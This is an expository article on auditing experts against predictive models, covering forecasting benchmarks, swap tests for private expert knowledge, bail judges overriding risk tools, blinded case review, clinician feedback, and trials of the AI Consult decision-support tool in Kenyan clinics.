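The summer lead is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 93% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. The spring result was similar, and was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer.

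*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, came to a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

An auditor can get reference forecasts about as accurate as those of a team of top forecasters without any training data, at least for short-term questions about public events. The expert should commit to a probability first, and the system should answer the same question on the same day, which also keeps the outcome out of its training data. Using several good systems seems safer than using one. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed them by about 2. Adding weak bots widened the gap, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed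 by 12.08 points.

A model's calibration still needs to be checked in the expert's own field. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Auditors who used an AI forecaster as their reference could have mistaken the better-calibrated AI researchers for overconfident ones.

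Experts who advise on policy also tend to make conditional forecasts, such as whether a ceasefire will last if sanctions end. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The auditor therefore has no reference with a comparable record for these questions, and can score the expert only if the condition comes true.

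The system may also be repeating a source that the expert has read. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI forecasts anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the news doesn't justify a change. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it benefits from this argument, but an auditor can check for anchoring by recording the market price alongside each forecast. If the system's forecasts rarely differ from the price, the audit is comparing the expert with the market.

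## Testing what experts know that the model does not

An expert can predict less accurately than a model and still have information that the model lacks. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and 100 of them are ill. A model that uses only the records must give them all the same risk, 10%. Classifying them all as healthy would be right 90% of the time. A doctor examines the patients and calls 300 of them ill, 80 correctly. With 220 false alarms and 20 misses, the doctor is right only 76% of the time. But 27% of the patients the doctor called ill are ill, compared with 3% of the rest, and no model could separate these two groups using the records alone.

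Suppose a colleague picks 100 of the same patients at random and calls them ill. On average, 10 of them will be ill, so the colleague will make 90 false alarms and 90 misses, for an accuracy of 82%. The colleague would rank above the first doctor on accuracy, even though only the first doctor knows something the model does not.

The heart-testing researchers could check what doctors knew by adding electrocardiograms to their data. Auditors often can't get the information the expert saw, so they need a test that works without it.

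### Swapping judgments between matching cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts know something relevant that the model does not. Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients with identical records and sends the other home. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the records, the admitted patient is no more likely than the other to turn out seriously ill. The test checks whether this holds across many pairs.

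1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible. Use each case only once.
2. Score the expert's real judgments against the outcomes, for example by counting errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two judgments, leaving the records and outcomes where they are. Then score the shuffled judgments.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
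5. Calculate the share of shuffled versions that score better than the real judgments, counting each tie as a half. This is roughly the chance that an expert with no extra information would have done so well.

With yes-or-no judgments, a swap changes the score only if the expert judged the two cases differently and their outcomes also differed. Suppose six pairs meet both conditions, and in five of them the doctor admitted the patient who later had a serious event. If a coin flip decides whether to swap each pair, there are 64 equally likely arrangements. One gives a better score than the real judgments and six give the same score. Counting each tie as half, the result is (1 + 3) / 64, or about 6%, which is weak evidence that the doctor knew something the model did not.

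In each of these pairs, the expert either got both cases right or made one miss and one false alarm. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the auditor weighs misses against false alarms, so an expert's general caution can't be mistaken for knowledge.

Pairs that don't match exactly can cause false positives, because the expert may be responding to a difference in the records that a model could also use. Alur and colleagues derive a limit on this. Let *L* be the number of pairs, and let *ε* measure how far the worst-matched pair is from the fair coin toss that the test assumes. Then

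extra chance of a false positive ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

If the true odds for the worst pair are 50.1 to 49.9, *ε* is 0.001. The limit on the increase is then 9.5 percentage points for 100 pairs and 63 for 1,000. The actual increase may be much smaller, but an auditor with enough exact matches should use only those.

### Emergency doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, adds up points for nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

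The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within thirty days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to the hospital within thirty days. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse events.

| | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an event who were admitted | Patients without an event who went home |
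|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Following the guideline would have avoided many unnecessary admissions but missed slightly more events. The swapping test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score leaves out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient who had the event in 42 of those pairs and the other patient in 2. Such a result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

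Doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count toward the score. The result shows that no model limited to the nine facts could capture everything the doctors used. A model with access to more of the health record might capture some of the rest.

The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An urgent procedure counted as an event, but only a patient in the hospital could have one. Some discharged patients may have recovered at home without a procedure they would have had if admitted. If so, the decision to admit partly created the event it seemed to predict. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that many mistaken discharges show up as readmissions. That reduces the problem, but the specialist still saw only patients who had been admitted.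 Repeating the test with deaths alone would be more convincing, if there were enough of them, because hospital care should prevent deaths and so make the doctors look less informed than they were.

### What it means if the test finds nothing

If the shuffled judgments often score as well as the real ones, the auditor has found no evidence that the experts have private information. They may still have some, because the result has several other possible explanations.

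The test can miss expert knowledge when too few pairs differ in both decision and outcome. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs of bleeding patients, six pairs differed in both, five of them in the doctors' favor. The p-value was 6.1%, above the usual 5% cutoff, even though the doctors' knowledge is obvious with 1,000 pairs. Audits should therefore report the number of such pairs beside the p-value.

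An expert's decisions may not show everything the expert knows. A doctor who admits everyone may still know which patients are in most danger, but swapping identical decisions between patients can't change the doctor's score. Asking doctors to estimate each patient's risk as a probability would reveal more.

**Experts who differ.** If a few experts use private information well and others act on misleading impressions, pooling them can hide both.

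With hundreds of recorded facts per patient, even the closest pairs may not be very similar. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly and that other statistical tests would probably detect more in such data.

They also warn that the test's results should not be taken as a recommendation to automate a decision.

### Finding cases that the model can't tell apart

Exact matching becomes difficult even with a handful of facts, and two X-rays are never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace matching pairs with groups of cases that look alike to every model of a chosen type. Let *Y* be the outcome and *f* a model's prediction. A group qualifies if, for every model of that type,

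|covariance of *f* and *Y* within the group| ≤ *α*,

where *α* is close to zero. In other words, none of the models' predictions has more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome inside the group. If the expert's judgment *Ŷ* still tracks the outcome there, the expert is contributing something that those models can't. Adjusting the group's average risk up or down according to the expert's judgment then reduces the mean squared error by

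covariance(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / variance(*Ŷ*).

The variance of a judgment between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so the reduction in mean squared error is at least four times the squared covariance. For the 1,000 patients with identical records, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05, which guarantees a reduction of at least 0.01. The actual reduction is 0.012, from 0.090 to 0.078. Adding the doctor's judgment would therefore improve the model's predictions, even though the doctor was right 76% of the time and the model 90%.

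Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. They compared the models with three radiologists, taking the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the three radiologists were about as accurate as the models overall. But all eight models predicted atelectasis for 148 patients (29.6%). Based on the published percentages, 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

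| | Correctly diagnosed, of 106 | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Total correct, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Each radiologist recognized some healthy patients whom every model had wrongly diagnosed, but also cleared some patients who had the condition. The results were similar for two of the four other conditions studied, and the remaining two had too few cases to judge.

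The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added to the model's prediction came from reading the same image differently. A better model might learn to do the same. Because a vote by other radiologists determined the correct answer, a habit shared by the whole profession could be mistaken for knowledge.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients. The 2,893 patients had 669 different combinations of the nine facts, so most groups of patients with identical facts were tiny. The researchers instead formed seven groups that no simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the recorded facts) could usefully divide.

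Among 724 held-out patients, the doctors' decisions were still related to events within these seven groups. But using the decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors added the most information in one group. In the highest-risk group they admitted everyone, so their decisions added no information there.

### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

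An expert's information can improve a prediction without changing the best decision. Every model diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. Radiologist 1 cleared 35 of them, but 17 of those 35 (49%) did have one. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, a hospital should still treat all 35 as having one.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object to tests like those of Alur and colleagues, arguing that an expert's opinion is worth consulting only if it could move the estimated risk across the decision threshold.

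Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 10%. Leaving a healthy patient alone is worth 1, treating a sick patient is worth 5, and mistakes are worth 0. Treatment is the better choice if the risk exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. A doctor who examines the patient will raise the estimate to 30% one time in five and lower it to 5% otherwise, which averages out to the model's 10%.

| | How often | Value of leaving alone | Value of treating |
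|---|---|---|---|
| Model only: 10% risk | | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Doctor is worried: 30% risk | 1 in 5 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Doctor is reassured: 5% risk | 4 in 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Without the doctor's examination, the best choice is not to treat the patient. If the doctor is reassured, that choice stands and the examination adds nothing. If the doctor is worried, switching to treatment gains 1.50 − 0.70 = 0.80. The doctor is worried one time in five, so the examination is worth 0.16 on average. An infallible test would be worth 0.50, so the examination provides about a third of the value of perfect information.

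If the two rewards are exchanged, so that leaving a healthy patient alone is worth 5 and treating a sick one is worth 1, the threshold for treatment rises to 5/6, or about 83%. Even when the doctor is worried, leaving the patient alone is worth 3.50 on average and treating is worth 0.30. The doctor's knowledge improves the prediction as much as before, but the examination is now worth nothing because it never changes the decision.

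The general rule is

value of the expert's opinion = average of (value of the best action after hearing it − value of the model's original choice after hearing it).

Shah and colleagues call the quantity in brackets boundary regret, and their proof of the rule was checked by computer. The rule assumes a fixed list of possible actions. A doctor's worry that doesn't change whether a patient is admitted could still change which drug the patient receives, and an auditor who lists only "admit" and "discharge" would miss that.

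### The chest X-ray experiment

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, which gives 25 combinations of reader and condition. For each combination, they estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved a model's predictions and how much it improved the resulting decisions. They used three sets of rewards, including the two in the example above.

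| Reward for treating the sick / leaving the healthy alone | Threshold | Combinations in which the reading ever changed the best action | Correlation between better predictions and better decisions | Strongest disagreements that didn't change the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1/2 | 25 of 25 | +0.48 | 11.2% |
| 5 / 1 | 1/6 | 25 of 25 | −0.05 | 28.3% |
| 1 / 5 | 5/6 | 7 of 25 | −0.11 | 97.4% |

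The last column covers the 10% of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most. When the threshold was 5/6, the model rarely gave a risk near it, so almost none of these disagreements mattered. An auditor who sent these cases for review would have wasted nearly all of the reviewers' time.

Shah and colleagues then simulated having a radiologist review only 10% of cases. With equal rewards, choosing the cases in which the radiologist's opinion had the highest expected value gained 0.088 per case. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold gained 0.074, and choosing those in which the radiologist would most improve the prediction gained 0.046, not much better than the 0.039 from choosing at random. With a threshold of 1/6, the first two methods gained nearly the same amount, 0.100 and 0.097. An auditor who can't estimate what an expert would say can therefore do fairly well by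 starting with cases near the threshold.

The experiment has several limitations. The correct answer was again a vote by other radiologists, and the researchers made up the rewards. The experiment used existing readings, so no patient's treatment changed. The estimates also depend on well-calibrated risks. In simulated cases where the expert's opinion had no value, multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.7 made the method assign it some value up to half the time.

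The choice of rewards matters as much as the calibration. Shah and colleagues ranked cases for review twice, once with equal rewards and once with a reward of 5 for treating the sick. At review budgets of up to 20%, the two lists had no cases in common. The value of expertise therefore depends on how much weight each outcome gets, and the auditor should settle those weights with the people responsible for the decision before ranking any cases.

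### Judges who override a risk tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether experts make better decisions when they override a model's recommendation. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw scores for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detain recommendations, or 18% overall. The judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, which leaves less room for legitimate differences in aims.

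Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the tool did would match it exactly, however strict or lenient the judge was, so only disagreement about who is risky can produce a difference.

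Outcomes are missing for people whom the tool would have released but the judge jailed. A rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could follow the trend in outcomes from strict to lenient judges and extend it to a hypothetical judge who released everyone, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. They repeated this for each cutoff on the risk score. The extrapolation was often short, because some judges released almost everyone with a low score.

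Angelova and colleagues estimated that when judges overrode the tool, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% and 10% shares are the same in the later journal version.

Surprisingly, these estimates imply that judges were, on average, jailing the safer defendants. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, but Angelova and colleagues estimated that it would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the jailed ones would have had a rate of about 9%. That figure is very uncertain, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. But the main finding doesn't depend on it. When the researchers extrapolated only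 as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

### What set the better judges apart

The researchers compared judges who were at least 90% likely to have done worse than the tool with all the other judges, the "better" group. That group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the tool, so differences between the groups may understate what distinguishes the best judges.

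The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and used the facts its scores are based on similarly. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the tool ignored. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group of judges, much as Goldberg modeled psychologists, by predicting their decisions from the facts the tool used. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, but the other judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they were responding to made their decisions less accurate.

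There are some clues about how the better judges differed from the weaker ones. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such reaction. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race.

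The better judges may have reduced risk as well as predicted it. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If the supervision and conditions helped defendants stay out of trouble, some of the judges' advantage came from these orders. Comparing misconduct rates can't separate this effect from better judgment about whom to release.

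The judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases, after adjusting for chance, did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were noisy. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges did better than the tool but couldn't reliably identify them, which would make it hard for a court to limit overrides to its best judges.

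## Reviewing the flagged cases and reporting back to experts

An audit can show that a hospital's doctors misjudge a group of patients without showing which decisions were mistakes or what the doctors should do differently. Experienced colleagues have to read individual cases to find that out, and someone then has to report their conclusions to the doctors.

### Reading cases without knowing the answer

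Reviewers should not know the model's prediction or the outcome of the case. If they know that a patient later had a heart attack, they will notice warning signs that would have looked ordinary on the day. If they know the model's prediction differed from the doctor's judgment, they may side with the model out of automation bias, or with the doctor out of loyalty. The auditor should give them the file as it stood when the expert decided, without the expert's name, and mix flagged cases with unflagged ones so that reviewers can't assume a case was flagged. For a scan, the reviewer can write their own reading before seeing the original report.

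Reviewers who work this way still disagree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had 108 physicians look for errors in records from clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The physicians had training, worked examples and regular question sessions, and two of them independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If half of all visits contain an error, a kappa of 0.22 means that two reviewers agree on about 61% of visits, compared with about 50% by guessing.

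Ratings this noisy can still be used to compare large groups of visits, because random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. They are a poor basis for telling a clinician that a particular decision was wrong. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe a safer procedure from a later trial in the same network of clinics. Two family physicians judged each possible treatment failure separately, discussed any differences, and called in a third if they couldn't agree.

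### Why some agreed cases need review too

Suppose a model and a radiologist read the same 1,000 scans and disagree on 60. Reviewers read all 60 and find that the radiologist was wrong on 20. They also read a random tenth of the other 940 and find one scan that both the model and the radiologist got wrong.

| | Scans | Reviewed | Radiologist errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
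| Model and radiologist disagree | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Model and radiologist agree | 940 | 94 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 154 | 21 | 30 |

One error in a tenth of the 940 agreed scans implies about ten in all of them, so reviewing only the disagreements would have missed about a third of the radiologist's errors. The estimate of ten is rough, because the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 53. Reviewing 282 agreed scans and finding three errors would give the same estimate with a narrower range, from 3 to about 26.

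The disagreements alone are enough to compare the radiologist with the model. If every scan has a yes-or-no answer, the model was wrong on the other 40 disagreements, so it made 20 more errors than the radiologist. Shared errors add equally to both totals, so they don't change that gap. But counting only the disagreements leaves shared errors out, which would put the radiologist's error rate at 2% and the model's at 4%, when the better estimates are 3% and 5%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests when the right answer is uncertain, reports that experts generally advise against retesting only the disputed cases, for this reason.

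The Kenyan records show that errors in agreed cases can be common. The clinics used AI Consult, a tool that passes a clinician's notes to a language model and returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one and red for a serious one. Korom and colleagues' physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final signal on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final signal on treatment was green. Some of these will be the reviewers' own mistakes, but an auditor who looked only at red and yellow visits would have missed all the real errors.

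### Counting false alarms as well as catches

When a model and experts disagree, the model is often wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reported 86 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the tool, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* shows how many false alarms a large audit can produce. The software compared its own findings with the radiologists' written reports on 25,104 chest X-rays and found a discrepancy in 5,289 (21.1%). An outside radiologist reviewed all of these and judged that 47 contained a missed finding that mattered to the patient's care, which left about 112 dismissed alarms for each one. Many arose from the wording of the reports. For example, when a report said "congestion" without listing each finding,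 the software treated the unlisted findings as missed.

The review took less than five hours, or about three seconds a case. But the reviewer was working fast and knew that the software had flagged every scan in the review and that nearly all the flags were wrong, so some real misses probably went by. The 47 misses that the review caught are 0.2% of all the X-rays, whereas *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* cites estimates that radiologists miss findings in 3% to 5% of everyday examinations. Those estimates may include trivial findings, but the gap would also widen if the software made some of the same errors as the radiologists, because it wouldn't flag those cases.

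The same questions apply to a widely reported result on liver cancer. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called LiON on 10,333 patients having contrast CT scans in routine care. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a radiologist and the AI read each scan separately, and a senior radiologist or a panel of specialists gave the final diagnosis when they differed. These reviews found 51 lesions that the radiologists had overlooked, of which 15 were malignant, or one for every 689 patients. The reviews led to 37 amended reports and 22 referrals to a multidisciplinary team.

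The paper's abstract doesn't give the number of false alarms. The researchers had planned to measure "detection discordance", according to a copy of the registration on Syfrah, so they have presumably counted the disagreements. The amount of senior radiologists' time needed for the 51 catches depends on that count. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) reports 0.70 false positives per scan for a different liver-lesion detector. At that rate, 10,333 scans would produce about 7,200 false marks, or around 140 for each overlooked lesion. LiON may do far better, because it was built to diagnose malignancy, whereas the other system was built to outline lesions.

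The 51 also leaves out any lesion that both the radiologist and LiON missed, because the senior readers looked only at disagreements. And the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients lived longer or had better treatment. A larger trial of AI for liver scans may answer that. Tundra Space's *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Assisted Reading* lists a planned enrollment of 40,000 people between August 2026 and the end of 2027. On days when a hospital uses the AI, radiologists will see its results only after saving their unaided reading, which preserves the record that an audit needs.

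### What to tell the experts

Health services have long measured clinicians' work against a professional standard and given them the results, a practice called audit and feedback. The standard is usually a guideline, not a predictive model, so the evidence on this practice bears only indirectly on model-based audits, though the problem of telling skilled people that they have fallen short is much the same.

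Ivers and Foy (2025) note in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* that clinicians reflect on such results best when they are not with a patient.

The first report should describe the pattern and name nobody. If emergency doctors in general overrate chest pain, a list of the worst offenders will lead them to argue about the list instead of the shared error. A sentence such as "18% of the high-risk patients we sent home had a serious event within a month" gives the whole department something to explain. The report should also propose an action that the doctors control, such as an ECG for a certain kind of patient. In a trial that Ivers and Foy describe, 144 general practices in West Yorkshire received quarterly reports on their own performance, along with visits and software. Risky prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the program had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which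 also depend on what patients do.

Each expert can then receive their own figures in private, along with the uncertainty range. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of pneumonias on average, and one of them has missed 4 out of 20. That is twice the average rate, but this radiologist's true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If 50 radiologists all had a true rate of 10%, about seven of them would miss at least 4 out of 20 by chance.

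A fairer figure moves each expert's rate towards the average, and moves it further when there are fewer cases:

estimate = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *V* / [*V* + *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*].

Here *m* is the average rate, *x* is the expert's own rate, *n* is the expert's number of cases, and *V* is the variance of the true rates among experts. If true rates typically differ from the average by 3 percentage points, *V* is 0.0009. The estimated miss rate is then 11.7% for the radiologist with 4 misses in 20 cases and 16.7% for one with 40 misses in 200. The second estimate is higher because luck is a much less likely explanation for a high miss rate over 200 cases.

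An auditor can also use the formula to set a minimum number of cases. They might decide in advance to report individual figures only when the expert's own record gets at least half the weight in the estimate (*w* ≥ ½). In this example, that takes 100 pneumonias per radiologist, or about 2,000 X-rays if 5% show pneumonia. A small hospital may have to report figures only for the department as a whole.

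### The right to answer

According to Ivers and Foy, clinicians commonly respond to performance data by saying that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate, or that they don't know how to do better. Ivers and Foy note that the distrust in the first two responses may be justified, because routine data often fail to capture differences between patients. An audit by predictive model has the same weakness. Experts who can see the individual cases behind a figure and write a reply next to each one can supply the private information that the model lacked.

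Experts' replies sometimes show that the reference model is wrong. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that AI Consult flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which the clinics don't routinely take. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, corrected this and other faults after hearing from its clinicians. An auditor who changes the reference model in response to such replies should rerun the whole audit, so that the experts who complained aren't the only ones to benefit.

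### How much feedback changes practice

The best summary of the evidence is the latest update of *Audit and feedback*, a review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials. It covers 292 randomized trials found in searches up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, clinicians who received feedback followed the recommended practice more often by a median of 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the 558 measured outcomes showed no improvement, and a quarter improved by at least 8.6 points. A pooled analysis that gave more weight to larger trials found an average gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) and an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.31 to 1.64).

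If doctors followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would raise that to about 66 on average. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderately certain. It judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Clinicians also often received teaching or reminders along with the feedback, and these may account for some of the gain.

Gains were larger when clinicians started at a low level, when the data described the individual rather than the team, and when feedback came with an action plan or through a respected colleague the recipient knew. They were also larger when clinicians were compared with top performers or a benchmark, but comparing them with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so they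 are suggestions for design, not established effects. An auditor who uses top performers as the target should first apply the correction for luck.

### Learning or discipline

The main argument for using audits only to help experts learn is that experts who fear punishment distort the data. Ivers and Foy report that feedback to endoscopists led some of them to game the targets. An emergency doctor who expects punishment for missed heart attacks can test everybody or record symptoms in a way that lowers the model's prediction. Feedback that people take as a judgment of themselves rather than the task may also lead to burnout or make them stop engaging with it. In the early twentieth century, the surgeon Ernest Codman published his own results under headings such as "Errors Due to Lack of Judgment". Ivers and Foy remark that such frankness would now expose him to litigation.

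The case for discipline is that patients need protection from experts who don't improve. Britain built its system for monitoring clinical quality after a series of scandals in the 1990s, including one over children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. Voluntary learning can fail to reach the people who need it most. When Penda Health began sharing scores with its clinicians, most improved, but those with the worst scores had slipped back by the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

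Asking experts to explain their decisions is a middle course that puts some pressure on them without punishing them. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 Chinese hospitals in which, each month, doctors among the top 10% of antibiotic prescribers had to explain why they hadn't followed the guidelines. The antibiotic prescribing rate for children with respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40% in the hospitals that did this, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% elsewhere, though the program also trained doctors and educated parents.

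Before collecting the data, a hospital should announce how it will use the audit, because experts who gave probabilities or explanations for the sake of learning will not do so again if their answers later appear at a disciplinary hearing. If an audit raises a serious worry about one expert, the hospital can open a separate inquiry in which the evidence comes from blinded reviews of a new random sample of that expert's cases, not from the original audit.

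### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is a decision-support tool, because clinicians see its signals while the patient is still there. But its evaluations measured much of what an audit measures, and one of them included a feedback program. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, deliver much of the primary care. They must acknowledge a red alert from the tool before continuing but can disregard it. For clinicians without access, Penda Health ran the tool silently and logged the alerts they would have received, as an auditor would run a reference model.

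Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the tool, or what the study was about, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

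| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The headline results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, come from the later period. In absolute terms, they imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

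In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left serious (red) ones unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't, in 35% to 40% of visits. Between the two periods, Penda began showing each clinician their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among colleagues, and added weekly coaching and public recognition for good users. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts, down from 45% of visits to 35%, which suggests that they were learning. But Penda was fixing slow responses and badly chosen alerts around the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the better software.

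Penda's measure also scores clinicians on agreeing with the model, even when the model is wrong. Reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis. Alerts about the choice of tests did not help identify errors, which reviewers found in 29.4% of red visits and 30.7% of green ones. Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts about tests would therefore have rewarded them for following the model without improving care.

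OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers AI Consult, funded the study, helped analyze it and chose the physicians who did the rating. The reviewers saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the tool from April to July 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. A case counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

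Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the records of clinicians who had the AI tool. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693), against 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, favoring the tool, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase.

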